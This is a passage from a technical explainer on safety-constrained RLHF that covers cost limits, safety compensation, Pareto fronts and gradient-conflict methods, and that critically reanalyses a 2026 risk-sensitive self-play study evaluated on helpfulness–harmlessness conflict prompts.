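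Dai and colleagues gave no guarantee of how fast this procedure converges. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove convergence rates for two related algorithms. They assume that at least one policy beats the safety limit by some margin $\xi > 0$, which is known as the Slater condition. Some multiplier $\lambda^*$ then makes the best priced score equal to $R^*$, the highest average reward possible within the limit. This also bounds the price. The policy with margin $\xi$ has some average reward $\bar R$, so its priced score is at least $\bar R+\lambda^*\xi$. That cannot exceed $R^*$, and therefore

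$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R^*-\bar R}{\xi}.$$

Suppose a known safe policy is 6 points less helpful than the best policy that meets the safety limit, and is on the safe side of that limit by 3 points. Then the right multiplier is at most 2, so the helpfulness weight is at least one-third.

The result implies that the best policy under an average limit is also a best policy for some fixed weighted sum. Using a limit doesn't make new trade-offs available, but it means the developer doesn't have to guess the weight. The proof assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately in every situation, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the equivalence is only a guide for a real model.

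### What an average limit permits

Because one multiplier applies to every prompt, a harmful answer can still score higher than a safe one if its extra helpfulness exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra cost. The address would score higher than the refusal at any $\lambda$ below 0.22. The policy stays within its limit as long as safe enough answers to other prompts bring the average cost down.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for cases where safe answers offset harmful ones in an average. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. In their experiments, one model started with an average cost below the limit even though nearly half its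 answers were unsafe, and further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

Their remedy is to penalize $\max(C,0)$ instead of $C$. The costs −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. A very safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one, and the average reaches zero only when no answer is harmful. In the phishing pair, both refusals have costs below zero, so neither is penalized and the more helpful one wins whatever the value of $\lambda$. The purported address has a cost of 30.25 and loses once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.33. The invented harmful answer that no single weight could handle has a cost of 5 and a helpfulness lead of 15, so it loses once $\lambda$ exceeds 3. Any $\lambda$ above 3 therefore gives the sensible result in every pair.

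Penalizing the average of $\max(C,0)$, where $C$ is the cost model's score for an answer, works only as well as the cost model places the zero point between safe and unsafe answers. A single safe answer mislabeled as unsafe can keep the penalty positive. Since this average is never negative, a multiplier updated by Dai and colleagues' rule with a limit of zero could rise but never fall. Peng and colleagues prove that their penalized problem is equivalent to requiring safety on every answer, but they concede that finding a model that meets this requirement is extremely hard and may be impossible.

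*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and adds a statistical test that provides this guarantee with a chosen probability. The limit still applies to the average cost, so the model with costs of −10 and 5 could still pass because its average is below zero.

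Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Under the strict form of their requirement, called first-order stochastic dominance, the new policy's median cost must be no higher than the reference policy's median, its 99th percentile no higher than the reference's 99th percentile, and so on throughout. This would rule out a trade between safe and harmful answers, but it is hard to optimise, so they require a minimum total improvement instead:

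$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost below which a fraction $q$ of answers fall. Only improvements count, so the relaxed version lets compensation back in. Suppose the reference policy's two answers cost −2 and 4 and the new policy's cost −12 and 6. The total improvement is $(10+0)/2 = 5$, although the worst answer has become worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the integral doesn't certify dominance by itself. They can reduce the problem by giving the highest costs more weight, which in the extreme case controls CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction. Because the distribution combines answers to all prompts, however, even strict dominance would allow harm to move from one prompt to another.

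### The Pareto front

Weights, penalties and limits are all ways of choosing among trade-offs. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and switching from the second to the first is a Pareto improvement. The options worth considering are those that no other option dominates, which together form the Pareto front. Among the three answers about the neighbour's dog, the safe partial answer dominates the bare refusal, which leaves full help and the partial answer on the front. Policies can be compared in the same way, usually by their average scores.

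Weighted sums can miss part of the front. Suppose three policies have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None dominates another. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy always totals 4, while the better of the two extreme policies totals at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the balanced one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) mention this well-known weakness when they review older optimisation methods in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*.

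This matters less if a policy can randomise. Choosing between the two extreme policies by coin flip gives average scores of (5, 5), which dominate the balanced policy's (4, 4). Mixing policies this way fills the gaps in the front, which is why Liu and colleagues could treat a limit and a penalty as equivalent. But half the users would then get an answer with a harmlessness score of 0, so a point on the front of average scores may be worse for individual users than a dominated one. Being on the front also doesn't make a policy safe, since the policy with scores of (10, 0) is on it.

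### When gradients conflict

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each objective has a loss, and the gradient of that loss points in the direction that increases it fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces it. Two objectives' gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. In that case, a small step against one gradient increases the other objective's loss.

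Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two parameters. There are two prompts, each with an answer *a* and an answer *b*. Each parameter is the log-odds of choosing *a* over *b* on one prompt, and they start at $(0, -0.5)$. A minor goal, with weight 0.05, prefers *b* on prompt 1 and *a* on prompt 2. A major goal, with weight 0.95, prefers the opposite on both, so the labels conflict on every pair. With DPO losses and $\beta=4$, the gradients are

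$$g_{\text{minor}} = (1,\,-1.76), \qquad g_{\text{major}} = (-1,\,0.24),$$

and their dot product is about −1.42. The weighted gradient is $0.05\,g_{\text{minor}}+0.95\,g_{\text{major}} = (-0.90,\,0.14)$. A step of size 0.05 against it lowers the major goal's loss from 0.41 to 0.37 but raises the minor goal's from 1.41 to 1.47.

Even here, increasing both parameters by 0.25, to $(0.25, -0.25)$, helps both goals, lowering their losses to about 1.31 and 0.31. This is possible because the DPO loss is curved. At the start, the policy strongly favours the major goal's answer on prompt 2 but has no preference on prompt 1. Evening out these preferences raises each goal's loss on one prompt but lowers it more on the other. At $(0.25, -0.25)$, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no small step can help both goals. Such a point is called Pareto critical. Even when the goals have opposite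 labels on every pair, some training steps can therefore improve both until the policy reaches such a point.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one model on several tasks, looks for such shared directions. Chen and colleagues adapt it to preference pairs under the name RACO. Each objective has its own DPO loss, and one update works as follows:

1. Compute each objective's gradient $g_i$ on a batch of pairs, and the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$.
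2. Find mixing weights $p_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one, that minimise $G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds the developer's weight $w_i$ to that weight, and form the clipped mixture $\tilde G_p$ from the results.
4. Move the parameters against $g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G_p/\|\tilde G_p\|$.

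Without the clipping in step 3, this is CAGrad with the developer's weights. CAGrad considers updates within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of the weighted gradient and chooses the one that makes the smallest gain among the objectives as large as possible. Chen and colleagues added clipping because the correction can favour a low-priority objective too strongly. In their example, CAGrad gives the low-priority objective a coefficient of 0.69 in the correction, and clipping reduces it to 0.05. The table shows the resulting losses, where lower is better.

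| Method | Steps | Minor goal | Major goal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient | 1 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad | 1 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO (clipped) | 1 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted gradient | 100 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 100 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO (clipped) | 100 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, only unclipped CAGrad improves both goals. RACO hurts the minor goal more than the plain weighted gradient does. It is designed to follow the developer's weights more closely than CAGrad, and it does, but it does not ensure that every goal improves.

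Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, where that loss has zero gradient, and is therefore also Pareto critical. The ordinary weighted gradient leads to points of the same kind. In the two-parameter example, the weighted loss has a single minimum, where the minor goal's loss is about 3.00 and the major goal's is 0.05. RACO would eventually reach it too, but by a different route, so its benefit in this example depends on when training stops. A large model's loss may have many critical points, and a different route could lead to a better one, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches, and Chen and colleagues note that they have no guarantee about performance on new data.

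### Why conflicting pairs keep producing a training signal

Vu and colleagues train with the same clipped method, and an inequality in their appendix explains why conflicting pairs keep affecting a policy. Let $q$ be the policy's implied preference for answer $y_0$ over $y_1$, the probability inside the DPO loss. It is above one half if training has made $y_0$ relatively more likely than it was under the reference model. Let $p_h$ and $p_s$ be the probabilities that an annotator prefers $y_0$ for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Suppose the objectives favour opposite answers by a margin of at least $\delta > 0$, so that $p_h \ge \tfrac12+\delta$ and $p_s \le \tfrac12-\delta$. Then, whatever the value of $q$,

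$$\max\big(|q-p_h|,\,|q-p_s|\big) \ge \delta.$$

The proof takes one line. The two probabilities are at least $2\delta$ apart, and by the triangle inequality

$$2\delta \;\le\; p_h-p_s \;=\; (p_h-q)+(q-p_s) \;\le\; |q-p_h|+|q-p_s| \;\le\; 2\max\big(|q-p_h|,\,|q-p_s|\big).$$

If 80% of annotators prefer $y_0$ for helpfulness and 20% prefer it for harmlessness, the rate at which the policy prefers $y_0$ must differ from at least one of these rates by at least 0.3, which is half the gap between them.

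This distance controls the training signal. The expected DPO gradient from a new label on objective $k$ is $(q-p_k)\,h$, where the vector $h$ depends on the policy and the two answers but not on the objective. If both groups prefer $y_0$ 80% of the time, the policy can reach $q=0.8$, after which further labels leave it unchanged on average. On a conflicting pair, no value of $q$ makes both expected gradients zero unless $h$ is zero. Vu and colleagues conclude that filtering out conflicts removes exactly the pairs that are guaranteed to keep producing updates.

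That conclusion needs two qualifications. The lower bound comes from the distance between $p_h$ and $p_s$, not from the conflict itself. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, both objectives favour the same answer, yet the policy must still differ from one of them by at least 0.2. And because both gradients lie along the same vector $h$, they can cancel. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the combined expected gradient is zero at

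$$q = w\,p_h+(1-w)\,p_s.$$

At that point each objective still pulls on the policy, but the policy no longer moves on average.

The inequality can give almost the same value to a real trade-off and to a choice between two similar refusals, so a large value does not show that a pair is useful. For the senator's address, which is a real trade-off, the scores imply probabilities close to 1 and 0, so the policy must differ from at least one objective by at least about 0.5. For the two bare refusals about manipulation, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.07, and the minimum distance is 0.41.

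The bound is also symmetric in the two objectives, so exchanging the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, or reversing both by mistake, would leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on the weights and on whether they apply to the scores or the losses. Equal weights on the *scores* strongly favour refusing to give the senator's address, because the harmlessness gap is so large. Equal weights on the two *DPO losses* give $q \approx 0.5$, which leaves the odds between address and refusal where the reference model had them, at least if the policy can adjust this pair independently of others. For the phishing pair, the break-even weight is also about 0.5 for the losses, compared with 0.27 for the scores. A label records which answer the annotator preferred but not by how much, so a method that learns only from labels cannot distinguish a leaked home address from a slightly less cautious refusal.

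## Conflict prompts as a held-out test of robustness

A policy can score well on average and still fail on prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict. One way to check is to keep some of those prompts out of training and report their results separately. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, a May 2026 study, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues do this with 100 conflict prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They conclude that training a policy to avoid bad outcomes helps it more on such prompts than training it for the best average, without lowering average performance.

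### Self-play on preferences

The study builds on Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use the hidden scores of the Bradley–Terry model. Those scores force preferences into a single order, so if most annotators prefer A to B and B to C, most must also prefer A to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that real preferences can be circular, which is why some theorists treat the problem as a game. In this game, two policies answer the same prompt, and a judge gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average.

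As in RLHF, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference policy. At the equilibrium, the probability of each answer is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{W(y)/\beta},$$

where $W(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\pi^*$ itself. The RLHF solution has the same form, with a reward in place of $W$. But $W$ changes whenever the policy does, so nobody can fit it once in advance. In self-play, the model writes the answers for both sides, the judge compares them, and each update moves the model towards the current win rates. For two candidate answers $y$ and $y'$, the loss is

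$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi_\theta(y')\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\frac{W(y)-W(y')}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

This is an online version of identity preference optimization (IPO) that uses fresh answers from the model. The logarithm also appears in DPO, but IPO gives it a definite target. If $\beta=0.1$ and the two answers win 70% and 50% of their comparisons, the target is 2, so training should multiply the reference model's odds of $y$ over $y'$ by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

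A policy that keeps adjusting to its own latest answers may circle around the equilibrium without settling. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play equivalent to online IPO converges with high probability, but its analysis also points to a possible instability. To prevent the circling, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, first make a provisional update to the policy, then use the provisional policy as the opponent for the real update.

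Horwitz and colleagues keep both kinds of self-play and change $W$. Suppose the judge compares two answers with the same eight opposing answers. The first has a 0.6 chance of winning every time. The second has a 0.75 chance against six of them and 0.15 against the other two, which also averages 0.6. Ordinary self-play treats the two answers as equally good. A risk measure favours the first, because it gives extra weight to the bad match-ups. The study uses two:

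- CVaR keeps only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the match-ups and averages them. With $\alpha=0.25$, that means the worst two of the eight, so the first answer scores 0.60 and the second 0.15.
- Entropic risk keeps all the match-ups but weights the bad ones more heavily. If $P$ is the chance of winning a match-up, the score is $-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau P}\big]$. The second answer scores 0.40 at $\tau=5$ and 0.29 at $\tau=10$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the score returns to the plain average.

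Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single policy playing against itself is still enough in a cautious version of the game, because both players value their own answers by the same rule. The cautious version might have required two separate policies, since one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

The risk measure in this training is based on an answer's worst match-ups against other answers to the same prompt, and it gives no extra weight to difficult prompts. The test looks at each policy's worst prompts, so a policy that improves on its worst match-ups may not improve on the test. Horwitz and colleagues also trained two variants that act on groups of prompts, one giving more weight to severe harm and the other applying CVaR across severity levels. On the random test prompts, both scored a few points lower than the policies trained with opponent risk.

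### The test prompts and the opponents

All the trained policies start from one small model already fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. The main text cites Llama 2 as the source of this model, while the appendix names Gemma-2 2B-IT, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Gemma is more likely, since Zhou and colleagues used it in the experiments this study extends.

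Training made ten passes through prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The test used other prompts from the same dataset, in four strata, or subsets chosen by a stated property:

| Stratum | Prompts | How chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | Uniformly at random |
| Conflict | 100 | Preference and safety labels disagree |
| Sev-3 | 100 | Unsafe prompts of the highest severity |
| Sev-Low | 136 | Unsafe prompts of the lowest severity |

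Each policy generated four answers to every prompt and competed against eight opponents. Five were the starting model at different temperatures, which control how random its output is. The temperatures ranged from 0.1, which gives nearly the same answer every time, to 3.0, which produces near-gibberish. The other three opponents were two versions of Qwen and one of SmolLM2, all small chat models from outside the project.

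In the test, a preference judge, which is a trained classifier, estimated which of two answers a person would prefer, and the Beaver cost model, from the Peking University group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, scored harm. The judge had also supplied the preferences during training, but the cost model was used only in the test.

### Why a win has to be both preferred and safer

Horwitz and colleagues report a combined win rate, in which a policy wins a comparison only if the judge prefers its answer and the cost model gives that answer the lower cost.

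If the judge considers only helpfulness, then of the three answers to the request about the neighbour's dog, only the safe partial answer can earn a combined win, and only against the bare refusal. In the other two pairings, helpfulness and safety conflict, so neither answer wins. A policy therefore cannot win on usefulness alone by always complying, or on safety alone by always refusing.

Under this rule, neither answer wins when the judge prefers one and the cost model rates the other safer. If ties are ignored, the two models' combined win rates and the share of these conflicting comparisons add up to 100%. Two equally good models would each win 25% of the time if the preference and safety verdicts were unrelated, 50% if they always agreed, and never if they always disagreed. A low combined win rate can therefore mean that a policy lost often or that most comparisons had no winner. A high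 rate is possible only if the judge and the cost model mostly agree.

The protection against default wins works only if the judge's scores do not depend on harm, and they probably do. The judge was trained on both general preferences like those in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF's *safety* labels, so it may score a refusal above a response that gives dangerous instructions. The cost model certainly should. If both do, the bare refusal wins on both counts, and the two conditions partly measure the same thing.

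The safety condition is also relative. An answer meets it if its cost is at all lower than its opponent's, so a harmful answer can beat a more harmful one.

### Scoring the worst prompts

Pooling a policy's results over all eight opponents gives one combined win rate for each prompt. The mean of these rates says nothing about how evenly the policy performs, so Horwitz and colleagues also apply CVaR to the prompts. If $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ are the rates in increasing order and $\alpha n$ is a whole number, then

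$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} s_{(i)}.$$

Chittepu and colleagues classify CVaR and the mean as spectral risk measures, which differ only in how much extra weight they give to the bad end of a distribution.

The robustness ratio is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}$ divided by the mean, as a percentage. Two invented policies with the same mean show what these statistics add:

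| Policy | Combined win rates on eight prompts | Mean | Worst quarter | Worst eighth | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 87% |
| Uneven | 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.575 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 17% |

The uneven policy does better than the even one on five of the eight prompts but nearly always fails on two. A developer who looked only at the mean could not tell the two policies apart.

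The ratio can mislead on its own. A policy that wins 10% of its comparisons on every prompt has a ratio of 100%, yet its mean is far lower than the uneven policy's and its worst quarter is no better. Chance also lowers the measured ratio. Suppose a policy's true win rate is 0.6 on every prompt, and each rate is estimated from 32 independent comparisons. The estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the worst quarter would average about 0.49 and the ratio would be 82% instead of 100%.

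### The results

The table gives the average combined win rate, in percent, on the worst eighth of prompts in each stratum. "Neutral" policies used the ordinary average during training. Nash-MD is a form of self-play that pulls the opponent towards the reference policy.

| Policy | Random | Conflict | Sev-3 | Sev-Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.5 ± 1.6 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 2.4 ± 1.7 |
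| EGPO, as published | 4.8 ± 2.5 | 4.8 ± 2.9 | 11.0 ± 3.5 | 9.1 ± 3.6 |
| IPO, neutral | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Nash-MD, neutral | 22.9 ± 7.8 | 28.0 ± 7.1 | 52.5 ± 5.3 | 39.2 ± 6.0 |
| Extragradient, neutral | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
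| Extragradient, entropic, τ = 5 | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |
| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

IPO with entropic risk at τ = 10 scores highest in every stratum. It scores 40.3% on Conflict, compared with 33.8% for neutral IPO, and 37.1% on Random, compared with 27.1% for neutral IPO.

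It also has the highest robustness ratio in three of the four strata. Its ratio on Conflict is 64.4%, compared with 58.9% for neutral IPO, and its average over the four strata is 69.7%, compared with 65.6%. The other four risk-trained policies have a small and uneven advantage over neutral IPO, with averages between 66.1% and 67.6%. Across all five risk-trained policies and four strata, the ratio is higher than neutral IPO's in 11 of 20 cases, lower in eight and equal in one.

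The table below gives the difference, in percentage points, between each of the five policies and neutral IPO on the worst quarter of prompts. The last row is calculated from the other rows.

| Policy | Random | Conflict | Sev-3 | Sev-Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Extragradient, entropic, τ = 5 | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
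| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Average | +4.7 | +2.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

Seven of the 20 differences are negative, including four of the five on Sev-Low, which does not fit the claim by Horwitz and colleagues that risk-sensitive training improves the tail consistently. Their claim that the gains are largest on Conflict does not fit these figures either. Only one of the five policies, entropic IPO at τ = 5, gains more on Conflict than on Random, and the average gain on Conflict is less than half that on Random.

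They also write that the advantage widens deeper in the tail in all four strata, but for the best policy it widens noticeably only on the unselected prompts (Random). Moving from the worst quarter to the worst eighth raises that policy's gain from 6.6 to 10.0 points on Random. The gain goes from 6.4 to 6.5 on Conflict, stays at 3.7 on Sev-3, and falls from 3.1 to 2.8 on Sev-Low.

### Whether caution produced the gains

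The neutral policies in these tables compared each candidate answer with one opposing answer at a time, while the risk-trained policies used eight because a single comparison has no tail to measure. The difference between 33.8% and 40.3% on Conflict therefore reflects both caution and the larger number of comparisons, which gives a steadier estimate of how good an answer is.

Horwitz and colleagues also trained neutral policies with eight opposing answers and plot the results in their appendix. On Random, these policies and the risk-trained ones are "largely indistinguishable", so the extra comparisons are the most likely explanation for the gain on Random, the largest in the tables. On Conflict, the risk-trained policies begin to outperform the eight-answer neutral ones on safety and combined wins, but mainly on prompts in the middle of the range, not on the worst ones. The difference is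 clearest on Sev-3. In another comparison that includes eight-answer neutral IPO, the entropic policy at τ = 10 has the best worst-quarter score in three of the four strata, with an average rank of 1.2. Preference win rates are similar throughout, which supports the claim that caution reduces average preference only slightly. In this fairer comparison, the case for caution is modest on Conflict and stronger on severe prompts, almost the reverse of the order in the tables.

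Even in that comparison, the policies differ in more than one way. The risk-trained policies were also trained with a sampler that put at least four examples from each severity group into every batch, so they may have had more training on rare, severe cases. Their training included prompts of the same kind as those in Sev-3, though not the Sev-3 prompts themselves.

Details of training can matter more than the choice between an average and a risk objective. The EGPO policy that Zhou and colleagues published scores 4.8% on the worst eighth of Conflict prompts. When Horwitz and colleagues retrained it in their own setup, with no risk measure, it scored 32.4%. The 27.6-point gap is more than four times as large as the best policy's gain over neutral IPO. Several of the study's broader comparisons use the published version as a baseline, which makes the newer policies look better than they would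 against the retrained version.

Some of the tail improvement may also reflect a general improvement. The worst-quarter gains and the robustness ratios together imply that the best policy's *mean* combined win rate on Conflict is about 1.4 to 5 points higher than neutral IPO's. A policy that improves by a few points on every prompt will also improve in its tail, without becoming more robust.

### How uncertain the scores are

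The worst eighth of 100 prompts is about 12 prompts, so an average gain of 6.5 points on them is a total gain of roughly 80 points. Three prompts improving by 27 points each could account for all of it. The 12 prompts may also differ between the two policies, because CVaR selects each policy's own worst cases.

The spreads overlap widely, and their meaning is unclear. Horwitz and colleagues describe them in the main text as standard deviations across runs, but in the appendix they mention 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. If the figures are half the width of such intervals, and the two estimates are independent, the gain on Conflict is about one standard error and the gain on Random about 1.3. Differences of that size often arise by chance. Both policies answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt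 could give a more precise estimate, but the published spreads describe each policy separately.

A breakdown by type of harm has the same weakness. Horwitz and colleagues report that the robustness advantage is uniform across 17 harm categories on Sev-3. If each of the 100 prompts counted in only one category, each category would have about six prompts, and its worst quarter would be one or two.

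More consistent output could account for part of the difference. The risk-trained policies vary less when they answer the same prompt several times. This makes a prompt's estimated win rate less noisy, which raises the tail score even if no answer is better. Users may well value consistency, but a policy can be consistent without resolving the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

### Whether the Conflict stratum contains conflicts

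Seven of the eight policies that Horwitz and colleagues trained for the main table do better on the worst eighth of Conflict than on the worst eighth of Random, so conflict prompts do not appear to be especially hard. They suggest that both strata contain ambiguous cases, while explicit violations give a clearer training signal. The scoring rule may also contribute to the difference. On an ordinary question, two harmless answers can differ slightly in cost for no good reason, and the preferred answer then loses its combined win. On a plainly dangerous request, a good refusal can consistently beat a careless answer on both criteria.

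The published figures also put an upper limit on how much conflict the test contained. A policy's average on the worst quarter cannot be lower than its average on the worst eighth, so the best policy scores at least 40.3% on the worst quarter of Conflict. With a robustness ratio of 64.4%, its mean combined win rate must be at least 62.6%. Assuming that comparisons without a winner still count in the total, the judge and the cost model disagreed on at most 37.4% of the comparisons in this stratum, even though its prompts were selected for disagreement. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about half.

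There are at least three possible reasons. The policy may have learned to write safe answers that are also useful. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this in EGPO's answers, which explained why something was harmful and offered a safe alternative. The judge may have learned enough from the safety labels to prefer the safer answer anyway. Or the opponents may have been too weak to give useful but dangerous answers. Horwitz and colleagues note that every policy beats the two highest-temperature opponents on nearly every prompt. A policy that always beat those two would score 25% on every prompt from them alone. On that assumption, the worst-eighth scores of 33.8% and 40.3% on Conflict would correspond to about 12% and 20% against the other six opponents.

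The judge and the cost model are not independent checks on these explanations. Both were trained on data from the Peking University project that also supplied the training and test prompts, so they may miss whatever that project overlooked. The policies were also optimized against this judge throughout training, so a higher preference score in the test could reflect better answers or a better fit to the judge's scoring. The cost model is the stronger check because the policies never trained against it.

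Readers also cannot tell from the study's description alone how many of the 100 Conflict prompts involve a real trade-off, because it does not include an explicit rule for classifying prompts using labels assigned to pairs.

The Random stratum may also contain many conflict prompts. Human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on more than half the pairs in BeaverTails, and if PKU-SafeRLHF is similar, a random sample of its prompts would include dozens that could have qualified for the Conflict stratum. Comparing the two strata would then show little about the effect of conflict, whatever the policies had learned.

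### What a better conflict test would need

A better test would start with a published selection rule and labels from more than one annotator for each pair. By rough estimate, about a quarter of individual labels in BeaverTails are wrong. If annotators' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would lower the error rate to about 10% for helpfulness and 13% for harmlessness. Annotators would also need to check that the conflict still exists in answers from the models being tested.

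Each conflict prompt should have a control that matches it in topic and severity but involves no conflict. For the request about the neighbour's dog, the control might ask how to keep one's own dog calm during fireworks. If a policy does worse on the conflict prompt than on its control, the conflict is a plausible cause. The difference between Conflict and Random in the present study has too many other possible causes to attribute to conflict.

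The helpfulness judge should disregard harm, come from a different data source and play no part in training. Safety needs an absolute standard as well as a relative one, so that a harmful answer cannot win by being less harmful than another. Reporting all four outcomes of a comparison (better on both criteria, only more helpful, only safer, worse on both) would show whether a policy lost or the comparison had no winner. It would also be useful to test two artificial policies, one that always refuses and one that always complies. If the policy that always refuses often wins on both criteria, the judge is counting safety as helpfulness.

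The compared policies should differ only in whether they use an average or a risk measure. They should have the same number of opposing answers and the same sampler, and each should be trained several times. The test also needs more prompts. If the spread of about 9 points on Conflict comes from sampling 100 prompts, reducing it to 3 would take about 900, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The worst eighth would then contain about 112 prompts, and researchers could read every failure to see whether the policy refused too readily, gave dangerous help, or lost a comparison that had no good answer.

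## Training experiments that merge or separate the two preferences

When an annotator gives a single overall preference, they resolve any conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness before training begins, and the label does not record how. If the annotator instead gives a separate preference for each, the developer resolves the conflict later, through a rule that merges the two labels, through the training objective, or by adjusting the trained model. Experiments since 2023 mostly favour keeping the labels separate, but nearly all of them also changed something else.

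### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, an early open model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. In each of three training rounds, crowdworkers compared three to six answers per prompt for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The researchers then fitted new reward and cost models and trained the policy under their limit on average cost. As the model learned to handle the existing safety prompts, the researchers also attacked it by hand to find new weaknesses.

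The test prompts covered 14 harm categories and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. After the third round, crowdworkers flagged 2.45% of the model's answers as harmful. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, which gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The human judges rated the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. GPT-4 rated it 245 points higher for helpfulness and 268 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, leads of this size correspond to winning between 80% and 89% of the time.

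Three rounds of fresh data would probably have improved such a weak model under many methods. To test the labels themselves, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the first-round answers by overall preference alone, and trained a model on those comparisons with ordinary RLHF. This model became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B but gained much less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. The overall preferences were also harder to get right. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

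Safe RLHF also had safety labels on individual answers and a limit on harm, both of which the single-preference model lacked. The harmlessness comparisons still seem to have helped, because harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier that predicted only whether an answer was safe.

Safe RLHF also compared its moving multiplier with reward shaping, which keeps the weights fixed and maximises $R-\nu C$. It tested seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100, equivalent to helpfulness weights from 0.99 down to 0.01, and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Values of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier.

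This result is a little surprising because, in theory, some fixed weight should do as well as a limit on average cost, at least if the policy is flexible enough. The best weight may have been between the values they tried. Changing the weight during training may also help in practice.

### Single and dual preferences on PKU-SafeRLHF

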